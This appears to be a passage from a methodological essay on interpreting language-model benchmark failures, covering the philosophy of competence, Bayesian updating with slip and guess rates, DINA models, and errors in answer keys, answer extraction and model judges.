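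Harding and Sharadin's version handles masks outside the model well, because it requires success only under some set of conditions. If a model declines a question under one template but reliably answers it under another, the first template was a mask. In their example, a content filter blocks every harmful output. The model keeps its general ability to produce such text, but lacks that ability as deployed with the filter.

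Masks produced by training are harder for the analysis to handle. If training worked so well that no prompt could get the model to attempt hate speech, it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. The analysis would then credit the model with an ability that training seems to have removed. Jaster describes the human equivalent, a comatose patient who would raise her arm if she intended to but can't form the intention. Harding and Sharadin offer a possible amendment, which requires some action that the model has a real probability of taking and that would lead to success if the model tried it. The original verdict looks less odd for knowledge, though. If training stopped a model from ever naming Oasis, the fact could still be in its parameters even though the model had lost the ability to state it.

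The two accounts seem to disagree about interference inside the network. While memorised answers were disrupting the general method for modular addition, there may have been no prompt under which the network reliably solved new sums. Removing those answers means changing the parameters, which produces a different model on Harding and Sharadin's definition. On their account, then, the original network couldn't do modular addition, whereas Millière and Rathkopf would say that it had the competence but the memorised answers were suppressing it. It is probably clearest for an evaluator to report both that the method was present and that no prompt made it work reliably.

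### Excuses that can fail

A sceptic can object that nothing would now count as evidence against competence, because a model's defender can blame any failure on the template, the tokens, the thinking allowance or some undiscovered interference. The conditional analysis makes this worse in one respect, since competence then depends on whether suitable conditions exist, and no finite number of failed prompts can show that they don't.

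Philosophers who study abilities and dispositions face the same problem. Some repair the simple conditional by adding "and nothing interferes", but as Jaster explains, nobody can list all the possible interferences in advance. Fara's example is a kazoo, which is disposed to buzz when someone blows through it, unless someone has stuffed it with paper, waxed its reed, put its end in honey, and so on without limit. These cases share only that something stops the buzzing. If "nothing interferes" just means that nothing stops it, then everything has every disposition. By that standard, a model trained only on text from before 1991 would count as knowing where Oasis first played, with something merely preventing it from saying so.

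The best reply is to restrict what counts as an excuse. Anyone who excuses a model's failure has to name the factor responsible, explain why it is separate from the competence being tested, and predict that the model will succeed once the evaluator removes it. If the model still fails, the excuse was wrong. Much of this standard comes from Millière and Rathkopf's discussion of Hu and Frank's experiment. Asking for an explicit judgement there was a real demand because it made performance worse, and an auxiliary one because judging grammar is conceptually distinct from tracking it. Removing the factor also mustn't give the model the answer, or its success wouldn't show that it had the competence.

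Chomsky's appeal to memory meets this standard. It implies that nested clauses will be hard, that clauses added at the end will be easier, and that pencil and paper will help. He thought that nesting a clause inside another of the same type is harder still. Limited memory alone doesn't explain this, so he also assumed that the mind has difficulty starting a procedure it is already running. He called this assumption plausible but not necessary. It is weaker than the appeal to memory because, without a separate test, it only restates the failure it was meant to explain.

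A dispute about analogies shows how the standard applies to models. Webb and colleagues had found that models matched or beat the average person on letter puzzles, in which the solver works out how one row of letters changed and applies the same change to another row. Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the order of the alphabet, performance fell, and they concluded that the models lacked a general capacity for analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which models do badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. This is a proper excuse because it makes a testable prediction, that models with the tool will do much better. A critic could still say that counting isn't a separate ability here, because coping with an unfamiliar alphabet is just what general reasoning by analogy involves, but that is a disagreement about what the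 test should measure.

Researchers can also define competence precisely enough for a model to fall short of it. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses paired questions about chains of "in front of" and "behind" relations, and requires a model to answer both questions in a pair correctly. On the shortest chains, OpenAI's older model GPT-4.1 did so for 97% of pairs. On chains of length 1,024 it did so for 57%, although its average accuracy was 73%. The paper concludes that the model performs reasonably well over a limited range but doesn't meet the requirement over the full range, which is more informative than saying that it can or can't reason about order.

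An undiscovered prompt might still work, but that is true for every model and every task, so it is no reason to credit this model with this ability. Once the other proposed explanations for the failure have been ruled out, anyone who still claims the model has the ability needs new evidence.

### When the ability is knowing one fact

Most of these arguments concern general skills. Knowing a single fact differs from having a skill in several ways, including how much we can infer from the model's other answers. If a model gets 199 sums right and one wrong, the wrong answer is probably an accident, because the method it used for the others applies to that sum too. But if it gets 199 questions about bands right and misses the Boardwalk question, it may well lack that one fact, because the other 199 facts don't imply it. We therefore need more evidence to blame circumstances for a wrong answer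 about a fact than for a wrong sum.

Memorisation also matters differently for facts than for abilities. A model that has memorised the answers to a test of causal reasoning hasn't shown that it can reason about causes, and one that has memorised a table of sums hasn't shown that it can add. But nobody can work out from general principles which band first played at a particular club, so storing the answer is the normal way to know it. Evaluators should worry about a model that has stored only the benchmark's exact wording, followed by the word "Oasis", and can do nothing else with the fact.

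The test for trying also needs care. Replacing "the Boardwalk" with the name of another club matters, and a model that still answers "Oasis" was probably naming a famous band instead of answering the question. It is harder to find changes that don't matter. Harding and Sharadin concede that any change to the input may be relevant to a very specific capability. Asking where Oasis first played seems to concern the same fact, but models often can't recall a fact in the reverse of the direction they learned. They may name a celebrity's parent but fail to name the celebrity when given the parent. Van Duijn and colleagues note that models reverse such facts easily when the prompt contains them, so the failure comes from how training stored the fact, not from an inability to reverse the relation. An evaluator who asked only the reverse question could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't know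 the fact at all.

An excuse for failure is, in one respect, easier to check when the task tests a fact rather than a skill. If a model succeeds at a skill only after seeing a few worked examples, a critic can say that the examples taught it the skill. But three solved questions about other bands can't teach a model which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. If the model now answers "Oasis", it either already had relevant information or guessed. Guessing is a serious possibility with such a famous band, so the evaluator should also add solved examples to questions about clubs where other bands started and see how often the model answers "Oasis" there.

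## How far one wrong answer should lower the estimate that the model knows

An evaluator might think it 90% likely that a model knows the answer to the Oasis question. The model then answers "Happy Mondays". How far the 90% should fall depends on the slip rate and the guess rate. The slip rate, *s*, is the chance of a wrong mark if the model knows the fact, and the guess rate, *g*, is the chance of a right mark if it doesn't. "Knows" here means that the fact is encoded, so a slip can be a failure of recall as well as a grading mistake. The same formula works if "knows" means reliable recall, but the prior and the slip rate should then be lower.

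Suppose the slip rate is 0.2 and the guess rate is 0.25, which is what blind guessing gives with four options. Out of 1,000 questions like this one, the model knows the answers to 900 and slips on 180 of them. It doesn't know the answers to the other 100, and gets 75 of those wrong. That makes 255 wrong marks, and the model knows the fact in 180 of these cases, or about 71%. With *p* for the prior probability and K for "the model knows the fact", Bayes' theorem gives the general rule:

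P(K | wrong) = ps / [ps + (1 − p)(1 − g)].

One wrong answer therefore lowers a prior of 0.9 only to about 0.71, so the model still probably knows the fact. A prior of 0.3 falls to about 0.10. The calculation is simpler in odds, because a wrong answer multiplies the odds that the model knows the fact by *s*/(1 − *g*), here about 0.27.

The result depends much more on the slip rate than on the guess rate. With no lucky guesses, as on a hard open question, an estimate of 0.9 falls to 0.64 instead of 0.71. If only the slip rate changes, the estimate falls to about 0.38 at a slip rate of 0.05, and only to 0.86 at a slip rate of 0.5. If *s* equals 1 − *g*, a wrong mark doesn't change the estimate, because a model that knows the fact fails as often as one that doesn't. Claude Haiku 4.5 came close to this when it declined 82% of questions under Epoch AI's old template. If its refusals had nothing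 to do with what it knew, and it slipped and guessed at the rates above on the remaining questions, a response not marked correct would lower an estimate of 0.9 only to 0.89.

### Three wrong answers

Suppose the evaluator runs the same prompt three times and every answer is marked wrong. If each slip and each guess is independent of the others, *s* becomes *s*³ and 1 − *g* becomes (1 − *g*)³. The estimate that the model knows the fact then falls from the prior of 0.9 to about 0.15, so the three wrong marks look like good evidence that it doesn't.

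Some slips recur on every run, because the answer key is wrong or the model always misreads the question in the same way. If all slips are of this kind, a model that knows the fact still has a 0.2 chance of being marked wrong three times, while a model that guesses afresh each time has a 0.42 chance. The two extra failures then raise the estimate slightly from its value after one wrong answer, to about 0.81, because a model that didn't know the fact would have had two more chances to guess right. If such a model also repeats its guess, the extra runs don't change the estimate.

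| Prior | One wrong answer | Three, all independent | Three, slip permanent but guesses vary | Three, slip and guess both permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

A few permanent slips are enough to make the calculation that assumes independent runs unreliable. Suppose half of the slip rate comes from permanent causes and half from causes that vary between runs. Three wrong answers then lower the prior of 0.9 to about 0.68, roughly where one wrong answer left it. Rerunning a prompt mainly tests for bad luck in sampling, so to test for another cause, the evaluator has to change whatever might be causing the slip.

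### Slips and guesses in educational testing

The two rates come from educational testing. Junker and Sijtsma (2000), in *Cognitive Assessment Models with Few Assumptions, and Connections with Nonparametric IRT*, named the standard model DINA, for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate", though others had studied it earlier. A table called the Q-matrix lists the skills that each question requires. Each student either has a skill or lacks it, and η is 1 if the student has all the skills required and 0 otherwise. Then

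P(right) = (1 − s)^η · g^(1 − η).

The "and" means that the examinee needs every skill at once, and the noise is slips and guesses. When a question requires only one fact, η records whether the examinee knows it, and Bayes' theorem turns this equation into the formula above. Test-makers still use DINA. For example, *Mechanics Cognitive Diagnostic* (2026) estimates a slip rate and a guess rate for every item in a physics test.

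The names "slip" and "guess" are a little misleading. Junker and Sijtsma describe the two rates as false negative and false positive rates, and suggest that real slips and guesses may be their least important cause. A badly worded task, a mistake in the Q-matrix, or a student who solves the task in an unexpected way can produce the same errors.

Their own data include an earlier study in which 417 schoolchildren learned, for instance, how stick A compared with B and B with C, and then had to work out how A compared with C. Other tasks used disks or clay balls. An answer counted only if the child's explanation showed that they had deduced it. On two of the three disk tasks every child scored zero, apparently because the disks differed so visibly that children could compare them by eye. On those tasks, the slip rate for children who could reason deductively was in effect 1, and the guess rate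 for children who couldn't was 0. With these rates, the formula returns the prior unchanged, however many children fail.

DINA gives each question a single slip rate. Baker, Corbett and Aleven (2008), in *More Accurate Student Modeling through Contextual Estimation of Slip and Guess Probabilities*, instead estimated the chance that each particular error was a slip. They worked in knowledge tracing, which updates an estimate of what a student knows after every answer. As Zhang, Baker and colleagues (2025) explain in *Carelessness Detection using Performance Factor Analysis*, this "contextual slip" is the probability that the student already knew the skill, given the next two answers on the same skill:

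P(slip at N | wrong at N) = P(known at N | answers at N+1 and N+2).

The idea developed from older studies that gave students the same questions repeatedly and called an error careless if the student got that question right another time.

Later answers can change the estimate a great deal. With the multiple-choice rates above, a prior of 0.3 falls to 0.10 after one wrong answer, but two independent right answers then raise it to 0.54. With open questions and a guess rate of only 0.02, a single right answer after the wrong one raises it to 0.78. A later right answer is better evidence of what a model knew when it made the error than of what a student knew, because the student may have learned the skill in between, whereas a model's parameters don't change between separate runs.

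Zhang and colleagues compared contextual slip with a measure of carelessness based on behaviour, such as time spent on a question, in 181 students playing a game about decimals. Students with more contextual slips did better on a later test, while students who were more careless by the other measure did worse. This makes sense because contextual slip is high only for students who already seem to have the skill. In the same way, a high prior will make a strong model's errors look like slips, whatever caused them. The calculation can justify checking the item for a fault, but it can't show that the item has one.

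### Fitting DINA to language models

Models that infer skills from marks in this way are called cognitive diagnosis models. *From Scores to Skills* (2025) applied one to financial language models, with experts deciding which skills each question required. Liu, Xu and Gu (2026), in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, fitted DINA itself to a much larger set of results. They started with the answers of 4,491 models to 1,324 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, and kept the 2,765 models and 903 problems with at least 5% correct. They sorted the problems into 28 skills by text similarity, then used the pattern of right and wrong answers to revise which skills each problem required.

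Estimated mastery averaged 0.50 for skills such as reasoning about integer constraints and 0.31 for modular arithmetic. The average guess rate was 0.15, and the average slip rate was about one half. If these average rates applied to a single item, a wrong answer would lower the estimated probability that the model knows from 0.9 to only about 0.84.

The estimated slip rate was much higher on problems that few models solved (its correlation with the share of correct answers was −0.88), probably because it included failures at anything a problem required beyond its listed skills. A model can be good at solving equations and still not work out how to start an Olympiad problem that involves one. The slip rate therefore doesn't show that language models fail half the time at things they know. A question about a single fact leaves less room for these other failures, because the fact is most of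 what the question requires, so slip rates from mathematics shouldn't be applied to factual benchmarks.

In *SkillEval*, Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave each of 3,811 models a score between 0 and 1 on each of 100 skills, instead of assuming that a model either has a skill or lacks it. They used 9,523 questions from five benchmarks. None of the five is a plain test of recall, but the results are useful for choosing a prior. For a new model, they began with a prior drawn from the profiles of 3,048 other models and updated it with each answer. Before any answers, this prior predicted the new model's benchmark scores with an average error of 9.5 percentage points. Twenty well-chosen answers reduced the error to 6.1 points. Even without those answers, the prior was much more accurate than simply counting the right answers to 20 random questions, which gave an error of 21.7 points.

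The extra answers revealed the new model's general level, but they hardly helped to predict which questions it would get right. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, predictions based on the questions' difficulty alone scored 0.68, and adding all 7,618 of the model's answers raised the score only to 0.69. For the Oasis question, an evaluator should therefore look at how other models did on that question, as well as at this model's overall score.

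A strong overall score also doesn't guarantee a right answer on a particular question. Arda and colleagues found that on 38% of the test questions, the strongest model was wrong and at least one model with 13 billion parameters or fewer was right. Some of those right answers must be lucky guesses, since there were thousands of models to choose from.

### Where the assumptions fail

Inferring that a model knows an easy thing because it knows a harder one is also risky. In *Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?*, Cui, Do and Sachan (2026) checked whether students and models that solved a problem had also solved all its prerequisites. This held for 73% of students' correct answers but only 48% of those from the best of eight models, even though that model was more accurate overall. The test is harsh because a problem had about 16 prerequisites on average. A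 model that had mastered all 16 but slipped 5% of the time would get every one right only 44% of the time. But students slip too, and they still did better. The gap may be wider for facts like the Oasis one, since nobody needs to know where a band first played to know its later history.

The formula itself assumes that a fact is either known or not. Recall the model that gives "Oasis" a probability of 50% at temperature 1. We could say that it knows the fact and slips half the time, or that it half knows it, and the marks would look the same. Cognitive diagnosis can allow for degrees. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond ID Embeddings*, who model students, use

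P(right) = g + (1 − g − s)r,

where *r* runs from 0 for no mastery to 1 for full mastery. At those two extremes it gives the same results as DINA. This is more realistic, but it adds another unknown, and quite different combinations of slip and guess rates can already fit the same marks about equally well. For one fact, it is usually more informative to report how often the model produced the answer, and under which prompts, than to estimate *r*.

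DINA's independence assumption fails more seriously. It holds that, once we know which skills an examinee has, one answer gives no further information about the next. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took wrong answers from models in the Qwen and Llama families and sampled 15 more answers to each question. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original. Compared with smaller models, larger ones made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. A larger share of their errors would therefore persist however many times the questions were rerun.

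Different models rarely shared these errors. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. A faulty question or answer key would tend to lead several models to the same "wrong" answer, so most of these errors probably came from the models themselves.

Thinking seems to make errors repeat even more. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem coincide. If *n* responses are wrong and *n*ₐ of them give the answer *a*, this chance is

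C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)],

summed over the wrong answers. If four responses say "Happy Mondays" and two say "James", C is 14/30, or about 0.47. Althoubi took eight samples per problem from two sizes of Qwen3, each with thinking switched on and off, so that the parameters stayed the same. C was higher with thinking on in all ten comparisons, across five benchmarks. Thinking also made the models more accurate, which left fewer and probably harder problems to compare. But the result held in all nine comparisons that remained after Althoubi restricted them to problems that both versions often got wrong.

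MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, so if wrong answers were spread evenly over the nine wrong options, two of them would match about 11% of the time. They matched about 60% of the time with thinking off and 75% or more with it on. Neither study shows whether the models knew the right answers, because a model that doesn't know the answer can also repeat the same wrong one. But if slips and guesses both tend to repeat, the last column of the table above is the most accurate, and three identical wrong answers should lower the estimate only a little more than one does.

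Rewording a question does not guarantee an independent test. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) tested models on superficially different versions of medical cases on which models were known to make mistakes. Models that were generally more consistent repeated the mistakes more often.

### Choosing a prior and a slip rate

A model's accuracy on similar questions is a natural starting point for the prior, but it needs correcting because it includes lucky guesses and leaves out slips. If *a* is the accuracy, then *a* = *p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*g*, and so

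p = (a − g) / (1 − s − g).

Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% on *AA-Omniscience*. If we assume a slip rate of 0.1 and a guess rate of 0.02, it knows about 88% of the facts. If we also count every response not marked correct as wrong, a wrong mark lowers the probability that the model knows the fact from 88% to about 42%. This means about 42% of its wrong marks should be slips, which an evaluator can check by auditing a sample of them.

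The evaluator should then adjust the prior for the particular fact, raising it if Wikipedia states the fact or if weaker models answer the question correctly. A question filter like SimpleQA's, which favours both hard facts and defective items, is a reason to lower the prior and raise the slip rate.

The slip rate, which is how often a model is marked wrong on facts it knows, is harder to estimate, and it depends on the item and template as well as the model. Rerunning a question reveals only slips that don't happen every time. A better method is to test the model on control facts, which it has already shown it knows, using the same template and grader, and count the answers marked wrong. This will probably underestimate the slip rate, because the facts a model readily shows it knows tend to be the ones it learned best.

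## Checking the answer key, the grading and the answer format

The easiest place to look for a mistake is the benchmark's own records. Checking the answer key against good sources takes a few minutes, and regrading a stored response takes less. Asking the question in another format requires new runs, so it makes sense to try that last.

### Errors in the answer key

A question's key should be its only correct answer, and it should be up to date. Suppose a benchmark's makers asked in 2024, "In what year did Oasis last play a concert?" and recorded 2009 as the key. The band reunited in July 2025, so from that month the benchmark would mark the correct answer "2025" wrong. A model trained before the reunion would still answer "2009". If the makers corrected the key, the benchmark would rightly mark that answer wrong, because the model's parameters can't hold the newer fact.

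Several teams have audited the answer keys of well-known benchmarks. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) produced *SimpleQA Verified*, the 1,000-question version of SimpleQA that Epoch AI runs. They removed 77% of the original questions, but this is not an error rate. Most of the removed questions shared a source with another question, nearly duplicated one, came from websites that restrict how AI companies use their pages, or belonged to an over-represented topic or answer type.

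Near the end, when 1,218 questions were left, the researchers checked for conflicting sources by comparing each key with the original reference pages and with the answers of several models that could search the web. For non-numerical answers, they corrected the key if they could, and removed 101 questions that were ambiguous or had sources supporting different answers. For numerical answers, they removed 44 questions because the sources' values were not all within 5% of the key. In total, they removed about 12% of the 1,218 questions.

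That figure doesn't apply to SimpleQA as a whole. It leaves out the answer keys that the researchers corrected, which makes it too low. But they had already favoured questions that three leading models all got wrong, which tends to keep defective questions and makes the figure too high. The test of stored knowledge in *The FACTS Leaderboard* also used models to select hard questions, but people then verified the 2,104 questions in the final set.

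A correct key can still be too narrow. Haas and colleagues gave each remaining numeric key a range of acceptable answers. For the longitude of Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, the key is 33.7738, and anything from 33.7586 to 33.8022 now counts as correct. This step removed no questions but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4. (The score is the harmonic mean of the percentage of all questions answered correctly and the percentage of attempted questions answered correctly.) Evidently, some of the model's answers that were previously marked wrong were about as good as the key.

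MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, has a similar problem. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimates that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors. Annotators labelled the errors in a subset of the questions by hand, and confirmed them against a question's original source where they could find it. Error rates varied by subject, and in virology 57% of the questions examined had errors. A wrong mark on a virology question is therefore much weaker evidence that a model doesn't know the fact than the overall error rate suggests.

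In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. Outside experts judged whether each question, answer and written solution was sound. Leading models also attempted each question eight times, and in-house reviewers weighed both kinds of evidence. If a question was faulty but repairable, two expert teams repaired it independently and the reviewers settled on a final version. 668 questions passed unchanged, 1,143 needed revision and 689 remained uncertain, often because experts disagreed or the reviewers lacked the expertise to settle the answer.

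A revision may have changed only the written solution, which graders don't use, so it doesn't follow that 73% of the keys are wrong. Of the 19 types of defect that the audit distinguishes, ten concern that solution, five concern the question and four concern the answer, which may be wrong, incomplete, too vague to verify or badly written out. An earlier review by the research organisation FutureHouse, which Zhai and colleagues cite, judged about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers likely to be wrong.

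Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised benchmark, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions where the original wording or answer key had been wrong. Errors in the benchmark therefore probably caused many of the models' earlier wrong marks on those questions. However, the audit used the models' answers as part of its evidence, so the new keys may be biased towards answers that models tend to give.

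Even a small error rate matters a great deal for a strong model. Suppose that a fraction *e* of the keys are wrong, and that the model gives the true answer to a fraction *a* of the questions, whether or not the key is right. If we ignore the rare wrong answer that happens to match a wrong key, the fraction of its wrong marks that fall on true answers is

ae / (ae + 1 − a).

The more accurate the model, the more likely it is that a wrong mark reflects a bad key. If 6% of keys are wrong, about 8% of the answers marked wrong are actually true for a model that gives the true answer 60% of the time. That share rises to 35% for a model that gives the true answer 90% of the time, and to 75% at 98%.

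An evaluator with too many answers marked wrong to check them all can start with those where several unrelated models give the same answer and the key has another. Tan and colleagues found that different models seldom share their persistent errors, so such agreement suggests that the key may be wrong. Models' confidence may also help, since Zhai and colleagues found that it was strongly associated with errors in the question or key.

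If the key is wrong, the evaluator should discard the mark but keep the response. If the correct date is 14 August but the key says 18 August, a model that answered "14 August" has recalled the date, unless it guessed. If the response is also wrong by the corrected key, the grading still needs checking. If good sources disagree and nobody can settle which is right, the question can't show that a model doesn't know the answer, and the evaluator should drop it from the count.

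### Extracting the answer from the response

The program that extracts an answer usually uses a pattern called a regular expression, which might take whatever follows the words "Final answer:". If the model puts those words in bold, the formatting symbols may come between "answer" and the colon, and a strict pattern will find nothing. If the model writes "Final answer: It was Oasis, in August 1991", the program extracts the whole sentence, which doesn't exactly match the key "Oasis". In both cases, the model gives the right answer but is marked wrong.

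Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, measured the two kinds of failure separately. They ran 36 open models, from 135 million to 70 billion parameters, on 15 benchmarks and told them to end each response with "Final answer:" followed by the answer. They then compared pattern-based grading with grading by a large language model that read each response alongside the answer key. People agreed with the grading model on 97.5% of the responses they checked.

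On open mathematics questions, the program failed to extract an answer from over 60% of Llama 3 70B's responses and about 20% of Qwen3 32B's. This lowered the Llama model's measured accuracy by 29 points, less than the failure rate, because many of the unreadable responses were wrong anyway. On multiple-choice questions, which are closer to a test of facts, the program could read nearly every response from mid-sized and large models.

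A low rate of extraction failures doesn't guarantee that the grading is right, so an evaluator also has to check what the program did with the text it extracted. Qwen3 32B lost 23.8 points on multiple choice, and failed extraction accounted for only 0.5 of them. It lost the other 23.3 when the program compared the extracted text with the key, as could happen if the program extracted "B. Oasis" and the key was "B". Gemma 3 27B lost nothing on the same questions. The grading moved Qwen3 32B down about 18 places in the multiple-choice ranking of 36 models.

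Number formats cause similar errors in other languages. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) examined MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems translated from English into ten languages. They began with widely used grading code that deletes commas, takes the last number after the word for "answer", treats a full stop as a decimal point and drops trailing zeros after it. If a model answering in French writes two thousand as "2.000", the code records the answer as 2.

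With this code, GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French, but most of that gap came from the grading and from faulty questions. Allowing for French number formats raised the French score by about 10 points, and correcting faulty questions, most of them mistranslated, raised it by another 8.4. The gap shrank from 17.6 points to 1.2, or three problems out of 250. In Bengali, Gemma 3 27B scored only 45.2%, mainly because it wrote its answers in Bengali numerals. After all the corrections, it scored 91.2%. These are math problems rather than factual questions, but the same code would misread a city's population or a mountain's height written in these formats.

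Careful extraction can avoid most of this. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) extracted answers with a series of patterns, and with a language model when the patterns failed. This method found an answer in 99.9% of responses. Human reviewers checked 1,280 items, concentrating on those marked wrong or unreadable, and agreed with the extracted answers 98.7% of the time.

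To check a single answer that was marked wrong, the evaluator can search the stored response for the key's answer and its common variants. If the model gave the right name as its answer, the mark should be changed to right, even if the model followed the format badly. But if "Oasis" appears only in the model's thinking, as one of five bands it considered before settling on Happy Mondays, the answer is still wrong. The model evidently connects Oasis with the question, which is a reason to test it further.

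### How model judges err

A language model acting as the grader can read a response whatever its layout. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a report on an open European model, switches to this method because pattern-matching rules were unreliable for models that sometimes ignored the required format. It averages the verdicts of three large language models, which agree with human marks much better than the earlier rules did.

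The choice of judge greatly affects the grades. On MMLU, pattern-based grading agreed with the reference marks of Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues on 88.1% of responses, while Gemma 3 12B agreed on 98.3%. The very small Qwen3 0.6B agreed on only 50.2%, and JudgeLM 33B, although trained specifically for judging, agreed on only 66.6%. The best judge for an evaluator with little money may be the small classifier that the researchers trained for the task, which agreed on 98.5%. The reference marks contain a few errors, so differences of a fraction of a percentage point between the good judges are not meaningful.

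To find responses that are hard for a good judge to grade, Haas and colleagues had the original SimpleQA grader mark each response ten times at a high temperature, then read the responses whose grades varied most. Some contained the right answer with something added. Asked who was governor of Assam from February to May 1949, a model correctly named Sri Prakasa but added that he stayed in office until May 1950. A judge may treat the addition as a contradiction. Other responses gave numbers close to the key. One question asked how many stars per hour the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify by 1913. The key is 200, and a model answered three per minute, or 180 per hour.

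The judge was also inconsistent about whether some responses counted as attempts. One model wrote that it couldn't find a Colombian footballer called Juan Guzmán born in 1988 and suggested that his name might be slightly different. Another replied that the television series *Severance* never gives the exact number of years a character worked in his department, which could be read as a refusal or as a false claim about the series. If the judge counts that reply as an attempt, it is an incorrect answer; otherwise, it is little evidence of whether the model knows the fact.

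An evaluator can repeat this test with little effort by grading the stored response several times, preferably with more than one judge, and reading the response whenever the verdicts differ. Agreement between judges doesn't prove that the verdict is right, because they all use the same key. If the key is wrong, even a judge that compares the response with it perfectly will mark a true answer wrong.

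The formula for faulty keys also applies to judges. If a judge wrongly fails 1.5% of correct answers and never passes a wrong one, its mistakes account for about 6% of the wrong marks given to a model that is right 80% of the time, and 22% for a model that is right 95% of the time. Judging errors that hardly change a benchmark's total can therefore account for a substantial share of a strong model's wrong marks.

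### Scoring the options by likelihood

Some multiple-choice evaluations don't read a written answer at all. The evaluator gives the model the question and its options, computes how probable each option would be as the next piece of text, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. If *x* is the prompt and an option consists of the tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, its score is

log P(option | x) = Σ log P(tⱼ | x, t₁ … tⱼ₋₁).

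The sum has one term when the options are letters, but when they are names, a longer name has more terms. No term can be positive, so "the Stone Roses" tends to score lower than "Oasis" because it is longer, which has nothing to do with the Boardwalk.

This method suits a model that has only learned to continue text. A model trained as an assistant may start its reply with "The answer is A", so that "The" is the likely next token and all four letters have tiny probabilities. The order of those probabilities may be a poor predictor of which letter the model would write at the end of the sentence. *ABCD* (Nowak, Cadet and Chin, 2026) cites an earlier finding that the choice implied by the first token often doesn't match the answer such models write out in full.

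Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, asked how far scoring methods like this explain prompt sensitivity, in which a model's score changes when only the template changes. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Ministral) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). Three of their six benchmarks were multiple-choice: ARC-Challenge and OpenbookQA, which cover school science, and GPQA Diamond, which covers graduate-level science. The other three, NarrativeQA, MATH and SimpleQA, required written answers.

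Each question appeared in 12 templates, which differed in their instructions and, for multiple choice, in the option labels and the requested form of answer. One template asked for a reply like "I have chosen option [choice]", and another numbered the options and ended with "Response:". The models used greedy decoding, so random sampling couldn't change an answer. The researchers scored the models in two ways. The conventional method used option likelihood for multiple choice, which was possible only for the open models, and extraction rules for NarrativeQA and MATH. SimpleQA had no conventional method. In the second method, Gemini 2.0 Flash judged whether each written answer matched the key.

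For Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of accuracy over the 12 templates was 0.28 under likelihood scoring and 0.005 under the model judge. Likelihood scoring gave the model an accuracy of 0.90 with the best template and 0.25, the level of blind guessing, with the worst. Under the judge, its average accuracy was 0.90. With the worst template, likelihood scoring therefore marked the model wrong about as often on questions it could answer as on questions it couldn't, so those marks gave almost no information about what it knew.

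The ranking of the models also became more stable. On ARC-Challenge, the rankings of the four open models under different prompt templates had an average correlation of 0.30 with likelihood scoring and 0.92 with the judge. On MATH, where the conventional rules simplify expressions and check whether they are equivalent, the two methods gave almost the same stability. The problem is therefore crude scoring rules, not rule-based scoring in general. Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from the evaluation and not from the models.

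### What a stable average hides

That conclusion is well supported for a model's average score, but much less so for a single question. Three students also marked a sample of the answers by hand, using 50 questions per benchmark, all 12 templates and one model for each benchmark. The table shows how often a question received the same mark every time.

| Benchmark | Model | Questions with the same mark under all 12 templates |
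|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1 mini | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma 2 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma 2 | 80% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1 mini | 68% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1 mini | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma 2 | 52% |

Over all six benchmarks the figure was 73%, which Hua and colleagues take as further evidence that templates have little effect. But on GPQA, the marks for 24 of the 50 questions changed between right and wrong at least once. Anyone who saw only a wrong mark from one template on one of those questions could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

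A model's average accuracy can stay nearly the same across templates even when many of its individual marks change, because the changes cancel out. For example, on a benchmark of 1,000 questions, a model might always get the same mark on 700 and have an independent 50% chance of being right on each of the other 300 with every new template. The standard deviation of its accuracy would be √(300 × 0.25)/1,000, or about 0.009, which is less than one percentage point, even though 30% of the individual marks are random.

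If GPT-4.1 mini performs like GPT-4o mini, which answered 8.6% of SimpleQA correctly in 2024, most of the 88% agreement on SimpleQA comes from questions it got wrong every time. The six questions whose marks changed could then be a large share of those it ever got right. The templates were also mild. Most only put a sentence such as "Showcase your insight by addressing the upcoming question" before the question, and none resembled the "guessing game" instruction that Epoch AI used to nearly eliminate refusals.

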